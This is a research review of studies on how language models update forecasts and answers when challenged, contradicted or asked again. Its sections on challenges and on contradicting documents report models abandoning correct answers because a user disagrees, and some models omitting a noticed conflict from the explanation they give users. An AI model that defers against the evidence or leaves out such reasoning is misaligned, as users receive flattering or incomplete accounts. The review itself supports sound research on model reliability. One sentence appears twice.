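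The ranking of those six models also changes with the instructions they are given. On forecasting questions with no special instruction, GPT-4o had the lowest step-by-step score and Gemini 2.0 Flash the highest. With either of the two instructions, Gemini had the lowest, and GPT-4o had the highest when told to argue only for its opinion. Update magnitude was a stable habit among people in the tournament, but the Martingale Score may not be a stable trait of models if a change of instruction can reverse their order. DeepSeek R1 is a partial exception. In an analysis that combined all three types of problem, it was clearly less entrenched than the others, and its updates were more likely to point towards the truth.

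Three further problems limit what the association can support:

- The analysis used the absolute value of the score, so a debate setup at −0.09 counted as worse than a step-by-step setup at +0.04. For debates, the result concerns predictable drift in either direction and not entrenchment.
- He and colleagues measured drift and accuracy on the same questions, without the split that kept the two apart in the tournament study.
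- They state in their limitations that they did not demonstrate the association for paper review. They blame the noisiness of acceptance decisions, which is plausible, but it leaves forecasting as the only type of problem where the score passed the test.

The models also reasoned only from what was already in the prompt, so the score doesn't show how they would respond to new evidence. In Akke and colleagues' study, models overreacted to the experimental results they received, so a model could be entrenched in its beliefs when reasoning alone and still overreact to new evidence. For future work, He and colleagues suggest adding a search for evidence.

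### Contradictions between related forecasts

Contradictions between a model's forecasts are another early clue to its accuracy, and finding them requires no updates. If a model gives the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance each of winning the same election, at least one of the numbers is wrong, whatever the election result. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that contradict themselves in this way are also less accurate.

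The researchers wrote ten consistency checks and applied them to two sets of questions with known outcomes, 242 from forecasting websites and 1,000 written from news articles. Their main measure of inconsistency is the profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting against the model's forecasts. They tested eight models from 2024, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and excluded any forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25.

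The table gives this measure's correlations with the Brier score. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters were less accurate. The last row instead gives the measure's correlation with errors on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects.

| Check | What should be equal | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) and P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
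| Paraphrase | Two wordings of one question | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) and 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) and the average of P(A if B) and P(A if not B), weighted by how likely B is | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on MMLU | | 0.55 | 0.38 |

In the Assad example, if a model gives a 20% chance that he falls and a 50% chance that Russia shelters him if he does, it should give a 10% chance that both happen. How badly models failed this kind of check predicted their accuracy very well on one set of questions and well on the other.

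The correlation of 0.92 is the highest of ten, all from a small group of forecasters, so it would probably be lower in a repeat. All ten checks together did only slightly better than an ordinary exam on this measure, though the combined figures were higher, at 0.85 and 0.66, on a second measure based on standard deviations. As Paleka and colleagues point out, part of the correlation exists because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. The same is true of any indicator that separates strong models from weak ones, including the Martingale Score.

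The differences between the checks are more informative. Someone who always answers 50% can pass seven of the ten, including the last three in the table, without knowing anything. That person fails the conditional check, because 50% of 50% is 25%, and also fails two others, one with a longer chain of conditions and one that splits "A or B" into separate parts. On the news questions, these three checks had correlations of 0.63 to 0.77 on both measures. Of the other seven, one did fairly well (0.54 and 0.71), and the rest ranged from −0.36 to 0.30. With so few forecasters this might be luck, but it makes sense that a check is a better sign of knowledge if an ignorant forecaster can't pass it. Excess movement has the same weakness as the seven checks, because a forecaster can do well on it without knowing anything.

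The expected evidence check applies the martingale property to a single moment. It compares a model's present belief with the weighted average of what the model says it would believe if B happened and if B didn't. On the news questions, the check had no useful relation to accuracy. On the website questions, the correlation was 0.20 with one measure and 0.77 with the other. These results weaken the case that satisfying the martingale property identifies good forecasters, although what a model expects to believe after hearing some news may differ from what it actually believes afterward.

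A model can do well on consistency checks and badly on measures of movement, or the reverse. Suppose a model gives Assad's fall a 20% chance on Monday, 60% on Tuesday and 20% on Wednesday with no news, and each day its answers to all the related questions are consistent. It passes every consistency check, but its forecasts move far too much. Another model might give each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning every day for a month. Its forecasts never move, but they contradict each other. Random variation between answers makes a model look worse on both kinds of test, so a comparison should average several answers to each question before applying either.

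### Ranking models by how much they learn from evidence

In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, Jenkins and Cardei (2026) used updates to rank models. They gave seven models 40 questions from the prediction market Manifold, each at four levels of evidence: none, neutral background, a short summary of facts, and further facts with analysis. For each model, they measured how quickly its probability for the correct answer rose from one level to the next.

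This rate of improvement was nearly useless for ranking the models. On a scale from −1 to 1, its rank correlation with final accuracy was 0.14 with one set of evidence and −0.43 with the other, and neither was distinguishable from zero. A researcher also has to know the correct answer to calculate the rate, so it couldn't serve as an early clue even if it predicted accuracy.

They explain this in the same way as the finding that small updates are a good sign in people. A model that starts close to the truth has little left to learn. If a forecast never moves away from the correct answer, its average rise per level can't exceed 0.4 times the distance from the starting forecast to certainty. A model that starts at 90% on the correct answer can therefore rise by an average of at most 4 points per level, while one that starts at 50% can rise by 20. When Jenkins and Cardei compared forecasts with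 equally good starts, the link between moving towards the truth and final accuracy became about three times as strong. They acknowledge that this is partly because a forecast close to the truth at one level usually stays close at the next.

The evidence may also have hinted at the answers. In an earlier version, the language model that prepared the evidence had access to the outcomes and instructions not to reveal them. The seven models' average probability for the correct answer rose from 52% to 69%, compared with 52% to 57% when the preparer had no access to the outcomes. An audit had found explicit hints in fewer than 2% of cases, so the preparer had probably favoured facts that supported the correct answer. The evidence prepared without the outcomes may also have been weaker, and Jenkins and Cardei couldn't separate the two explanations.

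Their most useful result for future studies is that differences between questions accounted for 85% of the variation in Brier scores, and differences between models for only 0.5%. If every model answers the same questions, the 85% cancels out, but the remaining 14% or so is mostly chance. Averaged over 40 questions, that remainder shrinks to 0.36%, so chance would produce about two fifths of the apparent differences between models, compared with about an eighth for 200 questions. These figures are rough because seven models are too few to estimate the 0.5% precisely, but 40 questions are clearly too few to compare models reliably.

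### The missing tournament test

No published study seems to have measured the update frequency and update magnitude of many models on one set of questions and then used them to predict accuracy on another. Several have come close:

- *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) mentions that expert forecasters make smaller and more frequent updates than other people, and that models in preliminary tests moved more when they read opposing news. It gives no figures for this.
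- Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* compared 33 features of forecasting bots with their scores in a spring 2026 tournament, using about 42 bots. None of the features concerned updating. None was significant once the analysis allowed for the number of features, either.
- Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, recorded an agent's probability at several points while it researched a question. They found that forecasts generally improved along the way, but they didn't test whether the pattern of changes predicted accuracy.

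Chai and colleagues also looked for reasoning errors in 150 research runs by leading models on 30 live questions. Runs with errors picked the correct outcome about as often as runs without them. Thirty questions are too few to reveal a modest difference, and picking the correct outcome is a cruder measure than a Brier score. Still, the result suggests that flaws in the forecasting process may be hard to connect with accuracy.

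The gap exists partly because most contests for models don't produce forecast streams. Metaculus (2026) told people entering bots in its summer contest that its normal tournaments "do not require updating". Its Market Pulse tournaments require bots to keep updating their forecasts, but those tournaments include questions about quantities as well as yes-or-no events.

Yang and colleagues' Prophet Arena is a better source because it already collects repeated forecasts of the same events from many models. The main obstacle is that its prompts include the market price. A model that copied the price would reproduce the market's updates and accuracy, so the test would need a version without prices.

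Each event also contains about 53 related yes-or-no questions on average. Forecasts for "The Celtics will win the championship" and "The Lakers will win the championship" move together, and the questions resolve together. A researcher should therefore split the data by event. Otherwise, questions about the same championship would be in both halves, and the split would not separate habit from luck.

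The rest of the test could follow the human study. On one half of the events, the researcher would measure each model's update magnitude, how often it reverses direction, and its Martingale Score from one date to the next. On the other half, the researcher would measure each model's accuracy relative to the other models on the same questions, then repeat the calculation with the halves swapped and with many different splits. Update frequency would be of little use because the schedule sets it. The researcher would need at least two separate streams per model to tell updates from noise.

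Past accuracy is the natural baseline, because people choosing between models usually have some track record to consult. In the tournament, update magnitude added little once past accuracy was known, and the same may happen here. It would be fairer to compare update patterns with measures that are available just as early, such as a model's distance from the models' average forecast, its score on Paleka and colleagues' conditional check, and its results on ordinary exams.

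*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), a study of human forecasters, uses accuracy in one season to predict accuracy in the next, much as an employer might. It assigns people who never update an update size of about 20 points, estimated from how update size varies with the number of forecasts. A value of zero would make them look like the most careful forecasters. Models that repeat the same number for months need similar treatment.

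The number of models matters as much as the number of questions. If the correlation between update magnitude and inaccuracy were 0.45, as it was for people, a test with 20 models would give a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.74. With 42 models, the interval would be about 0.17 to 0.66. Many bots also run on the same few underlying models, so 42 bots may provide much less information than 42 independent models.

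### Which models the test should include

The best current bots forecast nearly as well as professionals, whereas the forecasters tested by He and colleagues were close to chance. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

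The results are similar on ForecastBench, which regularly releases questions from prediction markets and statistical series. According to Forecasting Research's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the accuracy of systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind is statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. But the superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, so the comparison depends on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time.

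The test should include weaker systems as well as these, because if all the forecasters are about equally good, there is little difference in accuracy to predict. Weaker bots are easy to find, since a team of all 274 bots in Wilson's tournament trailed the professionals by 12 points. But very weak models give both noisy answers and bad forecasts, so including them could produce a strong correlation that doesn't help in choosing between two good models. The researcher should therefore also check whether the pattern holds among the strong systems alone.

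Researchers should also analyze complete forecasting systems separately from single models. Cassi's system combines the forecasts of several models, and averaging reduces random errors. This makes the system's updates smaller and its forecasts more accurate, even if none of its models updates well. For single models, researchers should use the same search tool and instructions throughout.

Pairs of models that differ only in their training for forecasting would be especially useful. Chai and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to research questions in stages and justify its probabilities. On 229 ForecastBench questions, its Brier score was 0.151, compared with 0.198 for the original model and 0.184 for GPT-5.5, which both used a simpler research procedure. The trained model and the original are the same size and started with the same general knowledge, so neither factor could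 explain a difference in their update patterns. But part of the training rewarded the model for changing its probabilities only when the evidence justified it, so the researcher would also need pairs whose training rewarded only accurate forecasts.

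## Does a model that is easily moved on a question know less about it?

Choosing between models takes many resolved questions, but someone who already uses a model mostly wants to know whether to trust a particular answer. The model's updates might help with that too. If it changes its answer after a single contrary sentence, it may have little knowledge of the subject.

### The evidence behind a probability

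Suppose two people both give a 50% chance that the next toss of an unfamiliar coin will be heads. One has watched 1,000 tosses, 500 of them heads. The other has seen none. If both began by considering every possible bias equally likely, Bayes' rule gives a forecast of (heads seen + 1) / (tosses seen + 2), which is 50% in both cases. Their forecasts separate only when they see more tosses:

| Tosses seen so far | Forecast | After one more head | After ten more heads |
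|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 67% | 92% |
| 10, half of them heads | 50% | 54% | 73% |
| 1,000, half of them heads | 50% | 50.05% | 50.5% |

The stated 50% hides how much evidence each person has, and the reaction to a new toss reveals it.

Log-odds make the reasoning clearer. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1−p)), which is 0 at 50%, 1.39 at 80% and 4.60 at 99%. In this form, Bayes' rule is simple addition:

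new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(strength of the evidence)

The strength of evidence for a claim is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For the person who has seen no tosses, a head now is twice as likely if the next toss will be heads as if it will be tails, so seeing one raises the log-odds of heads on the next toss by 0.69. After 1,000 tosses, a head is only 1.002 times as likely, and the log-odds rise by 0.002.

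The formula has no term for how much evidence a forecaster already had, so two forecasters at the same probability should move equally far on news that is equally informative to both. Suppose one model gives Assad's fall a 30% chance after weighing years of reporting, and another gives 30% because it has almost no idea. If a general defects, and a defection is four times as likely if Assad is going to fall as if he isn't, both models should move to 63%. But a reminder that Russia has troops in Syria should move only the ignorant model, because the informed model's 30% already reflects it. Being easily moved is a sign of ignorance mainly when a knowledgeable forecaster would already have the evidence.

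Confident beliefs also move fewer percentage points on the same evidence, but the stated probabilities already show which beliefs are stronger. Movement is useful only if it helps separate reliable from unreliable answers with the same stated confidence, or if stated confidence is a poor measure of reliability.

*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment close to the coin example. The researchers trained a small model on invented questions whose answers were 0 or 1. The first digit of each question showed whether its answer was fixed or random. They then added a copy of the question, with an answer, to the prompt. The model became more likely to give the supplied answer, even a wrong one, when the question had a fixed answer, but its prediction didn't change when the answer was random. The change in its prediction therefore showed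 whether its uncertainty came from ignorance. But its training prompts had sometimes included the right answer, so copying could improve its predictions. Chatbots learn many other ways of handling text in a prompt.

### Documents that contradict the model

Many chatbots add web search results to the prompt, so researchers have often tested what happens when a document contradicts what a model learned in training. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. The models answered each question without a document and then with one in which the researchers had changed the answer, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly. GPT-4o first gave the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation as 20 mg, when the right answer was 30 mg. It changed its answer to 30 when given the original document and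 to 45 when given an altered one, but still answered 20 when the document said 3, 12 or 300.

Wu and colleagues had access to token probabilities for three of the models, and averaged them over the first answer to measure confidence. The more confident a model was, the less often it adopted the document's answer, but the relation was fairly weak. Ten more percentage points of confidence lowered the chance of adoption by 1 to 4.5 points. Even at 4.5 points, a model would keep an answer given with complete confidence only 45 points more often than one given with almost none.

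GPT-4o gave up a correct answer for the document's wrong one 61% of the time, and Claude 3 Opus did so 31% of the time. When they were wrong and the document was right, both models adopted its answer about 90% of the time. They may have yielded more in the second case because they knew less, but the correct documents were also more plausible than the altered ones, some of which multiplied the true figure by ten. A fair comparison would use equally plausible false documents for questions the model got right and questions it got wrong.

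Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, came at the question from the other side, by asking whether models are harder to move on familiar subjects. For each sentence they added to a prompt, they calculated how much the model's probabilities for its possible answers changed:

change = Σ P(answer | sentence) × ln[P(answer | sentence) / P(answer)]

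The average of this over many sentences is called the name's susceptibility. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, real names were significantly less susceptible than invented ones on 73 of 122 kinds of question when the question was open-ended, and on 61 when it was yes-or-no.

They also counted how often each name appeared near its answer in the model's training data. The correlation between this count and susceptibility was only −0.23. Common pairs rarely had high susceptibility, while rare pairs could have high or low. So for this model, a large movement was a fair sign that a pair was unfamiliar, but a small movement was poor evidence that the model knew the answer. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a measure better suited to conflicts, because it tracks how far a text moves the model towards a particular answer, not just how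 much the probabilities change.

### What newer models do with a contradiction

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five more recent models on 450 factual questions, such as who directed a film. Wikipedia page views served as a rough measure of how often each subject appeared in a model's training data. The table shows how often the models adopted the answer given in a single contradicting sentence. The last column covers 100 of the questions.

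| Model | Sentence alone | After giving its own answer: obscure subjects | After giving its own answer: famous subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 85% | 54% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 64% | 43% | 71% |

When shown only the sentence, four of the five models adopted almost everything it said, however famous the subject. When the models had already given their own answer earlier in the conversation, the subject's fame made a clear difference for four of them but hardly any for Gemini.

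The instructions mattered far more. Every model adopted the false answer every time when it was told to rely only on the document. GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer 6% of the time when it saw the same sentence but was told to use its own knowledge, which can't have changed between the two prompts. Someone who saw only Gemini's first three figures would think it knew nothing about famous films, but it was mostly following what it took to be the user's wishes.

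Jeripity Venkata also checked whether models gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones. The prompt reminded the model of its earlier answer and then gave the contradicting sentence. Llama adopted the sentence for 83% of the questions it had got wrong and 57% of those it had got right. It had initially got about half of the questions wrong. From these figures, an answer that Llama abandoned had about a 60% chance of being wrong, and one that it kept had about a 29% chance, so knowing whether it kept an answer would help in judging whether the answer was right. For the other four models, the difference was at most 5 points and could have been due to chance, but three of them adopted the sentence well over 90% of the time, which left little room for any difference.

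When a document contradicts a model's answer, whether the model should switch depends on how confident it is in its answer and how reliable the document is. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model is 80% sure of one. It should switch if such documents are right 90% of the time, but keep its answer if they are right only 60% of the time. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) applies this principle in a system that separately estimates the reliability of the documents and the confidence of each answer, and shows the user both answers when it can't decide between them.

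When a model switches its answer after reading a document that contradicts it, the switch alone doesn't show whether the model was unsure of its answer or trusted the document. Whether the model mentions the contradiction may be a more helpful sign. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), only about a third of responses mentioned it, and those responses were much more likely to keep the answer learned in training. Gemini and two open-weight models often mentioned the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the explanation they gave the user.

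### Challenging an answer without giving a reason

A user who asks "Are you sure?" adds almost no information about the subject, so any change in the answer should come from the model's own doubts. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) tested this question and four similar challenges on ten models in 67,640 conversations. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and their accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

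Every model changed its wrong answers more often than its right ones, as we would expect if yielding were a sign of ignorance. The size of the difference varied a great deal:

| Model | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 2 | 53% | 70% |
| Llama 2 13B | 59% | 64% |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 10% | 13% |

GPT-4's changes were the most informative of these. It had answered about 88% of the questions correctly, and out of 100 answers it would change about nine right ones and three or four wrong ones. The answers it changed were therefore about three times as likely to have been wrong as the answers it kept (about 28% compared with 9%). But most of the answers it changed were correct, so a user who always took its second answer would have been worse off.

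The wording of the challenge made a large difference. "Are you absolutely certain about that?" changed 24% of answers, and "I don't think so, are you sure?" changed 57%. The only reason either challenge gives to doubt the answer is that the second user disagrees.

Newer models still differ widely in how they respond to being questioned. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, asked four models 200 reasoning and mathematics questions, then asked "Are you sure?" GPT-5.2 went from 133 correct answers to 67, so it must have abandoned at least 66 correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about as many correct answers as before, and Gemini 3 Pro mostly kept its answers.

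*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) added an argument to the challenge. The researchers gave seven models multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects and, whenever a model answered correctly, showed it an argument for a wrong option. Qwen3.5-35B gave up 17.5% of its correct answers and Llama 3.1 8B gave up 97.3%. The models changed their answers more often when told they had written the argument themselves in an earlier session than when given no author, by 19 percentage points for Qwen3.5-4B. They had written the arguments, but only because the researchers had told them to defend a wrong option.

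 The models really had written these arguments, but only because the researchers had told them to defend a wrong option.

Differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in these rates, and differences between subjects for only 9%. This suggests that yielding reflects a model's general disposition much more than its knowledge of a subject. But the analysis used average rates for whole subjects, so it can't show how much a model's readiness to yield varies from one question to the next. The study also left out answers that were wrong from the start. The answers that models later abandoned had contained more hedging words, which is some sign of a link between yielding and doubt.

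### Stubbornness and oversensitivity in the same model

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, separated the effect of seeing one's own earlier answer from the effect of new advice, which are mixed together in an ordinary conversation. They asked models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, to choose between two latitudes for a city. The model then received advice from an invented second model with a stated accuracy. In half of the conditions the model could see its first answer, and in the other half it was hidden.

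Gemma changed its first answer 13% of the time when the prompt showed that answer and 33% of the time when the prompt hid it. Showing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence, although it added no new evidence. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model.

Gemma also gave too much weight to disagreement. With the first answer hidden, its confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as it should have after opposing advice, but only 1.1 times as far after supporting advice. Suppose a model is 80% sure and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Bayes' rule lowers the odds from 4 to about 1.7, so the model should still be 63% sure. A drop 2.58 times as large would leave it 37% sure, and it would switch answers.

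Gemma's confidence still affected whether it changed its answer. When the adviser was 50% accurate, Gemma changed most answers in which it had less than 77% confidence and kept most of the others. When the adviser was 70% accurate, that threshold rose to 96%. A rational model would have had thresholds of 50% and 70%. So yielding separated Gemma's more confident answers from its less confident ones, but the researchers already had its confidence from the token probabilities.

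### How deference hides what a model knows

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people like agreement. Saadat and Nemzer cite earlier research in which raters sometimes preferred a wrong but agreeable answer to a correct one. A model trained on such ratings can learn to apologise and change its answer whenever a user objects. Kumaran and colleagues think this may contribute to the excessive weight models give to opposing advice, though it doesn't explain why Gemma changed its answer less often when that answer was visible.

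A deferential model treats the objection itself as strong evidence. Take three answers held with 60%, 90% and 99% confidence, or log-odds of 0.4, 2.2 and 4.6. If an objection lowers the log-odds by 1, the model abandons only the 60% answer. If it lowers them by 3, the model also abandons the 90% answer, and if it lowers them by 6, the model abandons all three. At that point its changes reveal nothing about what it knows. The same is true of a model that gives objections no weight and so never changes its mind.

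A challenge is therefore informative only if it changes some of a model's answers but not others. The strength this requires differs between models, and Laban and colleagues' results suggest that a few words can change it. Some deference is also reasonable, because people are more likely to object when an answer is wrong.

### Asking again instead of arguing

Another way to look for ignorance is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. The best-known version is semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described in 2024. It groups the answers by meaning, so that "Ottawa" and "It's Ottawa" count as the same, and calculates

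entropy = −Σ (share of answers in a group) × ln(share of answers in the group)

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the example of a model that, when asked for the capital of Canada, answers Toronto twice, Montreal once and Vancouver once. The entropy of these answers is 1.04, but it would have been zero if every answer had been Ottawa. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that high entropy reveals only the false statements that a model makes up more or less arbitrarily.

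This method mostly avoids the problem of deference, because nobody disagrees with the model, but it still depends on how the question is worded. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore paraphrase the question as well as repeating it. In *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, they report better error detection on two sets of questions.

In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, when Gemma could see neither its first answer nor any advice, it was in effect answering the question again. The less confident it had been the first time, the more often its answer changed. Researchers studying whether models yield when challenged need this comparison, or they will count ordinary variation as a response to the challenge.

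### Does movement add anything?

How easily a model changes its answer overlaps with the spread of its answers and its stated confidence, so it adds information about reliability only if it still predicts errors once the other two are known. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) found that token probabilities only partly explain whether a model keeps its answer when asked to think again. The rest could reflect what the model knows or sensitivity to the prompt, since the study found that phrasing easily affects the result.

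*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) comes closest to the coin example. It estimates beliefs from the internal activity of 12 models and measures how well each belief holds up alongside other statements that the model doesn't reject. If a model were equally sure that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also found it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden, its belief about Oslo would be less stable than its belief about Paris. The stability score is the share of these statements that, when the model takes them as given, leave its confidence in the belief above a threshold.

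The researchers then paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, and challenged the model three times on each. The less stable beliefs moved more in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. This is some evidence that beliefs with equal probabilities can have different amounts of support. But the typical difference was only 1 to 3 percentage points, and in 24 of the 36 combinations it could have been due to chance. The experiment tested whether less stable beliefs move more, not whether they are more often wrong.

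Wu and colleagues compared a model's answers with and without a document and kept the one with the higher token probability, after an adjustment because documents generally raise these probabilities. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 62% to 75%, although it also became more likely to reject a correct document. This shows that the two probabilities together can help to choose an answer, but not that the change between them predicts errors better than the probability without the document does alone.

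A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could record a model's stated confidence on several hundred questions and ask each question ten times. Then, in a new conversation that hides the first answer, they could present a mild, false objection from a source of stated accuracy. The objections should be equally plausible whether the first answer was right or wrong. On half of the questions, the researchers would fit one formula that predicts errors from confidence and the spread of the repeated answers, and another that also uses how far the objection moved the model. They would then compare the two formulas on the other half. Because the objections require extra queries, the first formula should get the same number of extra repeated answers. No published study seems to have made this comparison, so there is no good evidence yet that challenging an answer is more useful for predicting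 errors than repeating the question.

### The model that is wrong and never moves

Someone who has watched 1,000 tosses of the wrong coin is as hard to move as someone who has watched 1,000 tosses of the right one. Similarly, a model whose training data repeated a mistake many times can give the same false answer every time, with high confidence, and keep it when challenged. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that such a belief would be "highly stable without being reliable".

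These errors are common enough to matter. In Laban and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 kept about 70% of its wrong answers. Saadat and Nemzer describe a 2022 test built around popular misconceptions. The best model answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people. Larger models sometimes did worse because they had learned the misconceptions better.

Repeating the question doesn't help, because agreement between a model's answers measures its confidence in itself, as the MIT Jameel Clinic points out. Newer methods recover some of these cases. *Semantic Energy* (2025) uses the raw scores from which a model calculates its token probabilities. Among answers that semantic entropy treats as certain, this method was on average over 13% better at separating right from wrong. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines answer spread with token probabilities, because each misses errors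 that the other catches, but consistent and confident errors remain hard to detect.

Finding the rest takes information from outside the model, such as a reliable reference work or the outcomes of similar questions.

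## Does making a model's updates more orderly make it more accurate?

If small, well-behaved updates are associated with accuracy, a developer might try to produce them on purpose. Whether that improves accuracy depends on why the two are associated. In the tournament, people seem to have made small updates mostly because their first forecasts were good, and artificially shrinking everyone's updates made the last forecasts slightly worse. Shrinking a model's updates could also fail to improve its accuracy, and small updates would no longer be a sign that a model started with good forecasts.

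### Averaging each forecast with the last one

The simplest way to shrink updates is to publish the average of the model's new belief and its last published forecast. Suppose a weak model's belief typically moves 10 points a week, in no predictable direction. With averaging, its published forecasts typically move about 6 points. Averaging adds no information, but it makes the model's updates similar in size to a better forecaster's.

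Averaging can still help by reducing noise in the readings. If a model's belief stays at 30% and its readings vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, averaging cuts the standard deviation to 2.9 points. The typical change between forecasts falls from 5.6 points to 2.3, and the expected Brier score improves by about 0.0017.

The drawback is that the published forecast responds slowly to real news. If decisive news takes the model's belief from 30% to 90%, the published forecast goes to 60%, then 75%, then 82.5%. If 90% is right, the delay adds 0.09 to the expected Brier score of the first forecast after the news and 0.12 in total. Noise reduction lowers the expected score by only 0.0017 per forecast, so it takes about 72 forecasts to offset one such delay.

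The smoothed updates are also less rational than the original ones, because anyone who knows the rule can predict another rise after the 60%. Averaging several separate runs from the same date, as the AIA Forecaster does, removes noise without delay. Like smoothing, this makes updates smaller, but it also makes the forecasts better.

### A filter for volatile forecasts

*Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (Foster and Stine, 2021) introduces a more careful correction called a martingale filter. It relies on the fact that all the forecasts in a stream concern the same outcome, so a piece of news should, on average, affect every forecast equally from the time it arrives. If news typically moves the forecasts a lot and the effect then fades, the forecaster is overreacting at first.

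Suppose the first day's news typically moves the first forecast by 12 points, but accounts for only 6 points of the second forecast and 3 points of the third. The filter replaces all three weights with their average, 7. If the news is really worth 5 points, the filter reduces the total squared error in the weights from 54 (49 + 1 + 4) to 12 (4 + 4 + 4).

The total improves whatever the news is really worth, because

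total error before = total error after + Σ (weight − average weight)²

and the last term can't be negative. In the example it is 25 + 1 + 16 = 42, the difference between 54 and 12. But the improvement may not reach every forecast. If the news is really worth 3 points, the total still falls by 42, but the third forecast, which had the weight exactly right, is now 4 points off.

The guarantee therefore covers the expected squared error summed over a whole stream, not the error of the last forecast or the error on any particular stream. It also requires the right weights, which in practice have to come from data on many similar streams, and it assumes each new piece of information is uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The proof doesn't cover volatility, and the filter sometimes produces probabilities below 0% or above 100%.

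Foster and Stine tested the filter on basketball, using scores recorded every 15 seconds in 4,622 professional games. Their first model predicted the winner from only the current score and which team was at home, so it treated a five-point lead in the first quarter like a five-point lead with ten seconds left. They applied the filter to a second model, which also used the time remaining. These are the results for the 1,161 games in the test season. Each stream started at 50%, so movement should average 0.25.

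| Forecasts | Mean squared error | Average movement |
|---|---|---|
| Score and home team | 0.1649 | 0.437 |
| Score, home team and time | 0.1598 | 0.377 |
| The same, filtered | 0.1589 | 0.253 |

The filter removed nearly all the excess movement but improved accuracy by only 0.0009, a gain too consistent to be chance. Accounting for the time left reduced the error by 0.0051 while removing only half as much movement. Modeling the game better therefore mattered far more than making the updates orderly, but someone who judged the models by excess movement alone would have preferred the filter.

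A similar filter might help a language model whose estimates regularly move too far in response to news and then move back. The filter would need many complete streams with the same schedule, so that the weights from past questions would apply to new ones.

### Training a model to agree with itself

A developer could also aim directly for the martingale property. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether models have this property when they receive no new information. They showed models from 2023 and earlier the results of 50 flips of a possibly biased coin and had them generate further results. The flips a model generates contain no new information about the coin, so its average prediction shouldn't drift as it generates more.

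With 25 invented flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian forecaster, though GPT-4 often didn't. With 100 flips, more models fell outside that range. The researchers give the example of a drug company that has results for half of its patients and uses a model to fill in the rest. If the predictions drift, the conclusion may depend on which patient's results the model fills in first.

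Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, looked for the same fault using ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had two small models answer each question repeatedly, with the earlier answers in context, and recorded the probability of each option at every step. Here the probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

Two methods reduced the early drift, and combining them reduced it most. The first was to put a few sample answers in the prompt that the model had given when asked the question separately. The second was to train the model so that its early probabilities matched the ones it would reach a few answers later. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B chose the right answer on three tests.

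| Method | General knowledge | Science | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct question | 61.2% | 80.5% | 78.0% |
| Repeated answers | 46.0% | 62.6% | 50.0% |
| Repeated answers, five samples in the prompt | 61.2% | 80.7% | 78.0% |
| Five samples in the prompt, after training | 62.2% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

Coherence rose, but accuracy only returned to its level with a single direct question. The second row shows that probabilities can stabilize on their own while the answers are still much worse. With training and five samples, calibration error was lower than for a direct question on all three tests, but with training and one sample it was lower on only one.

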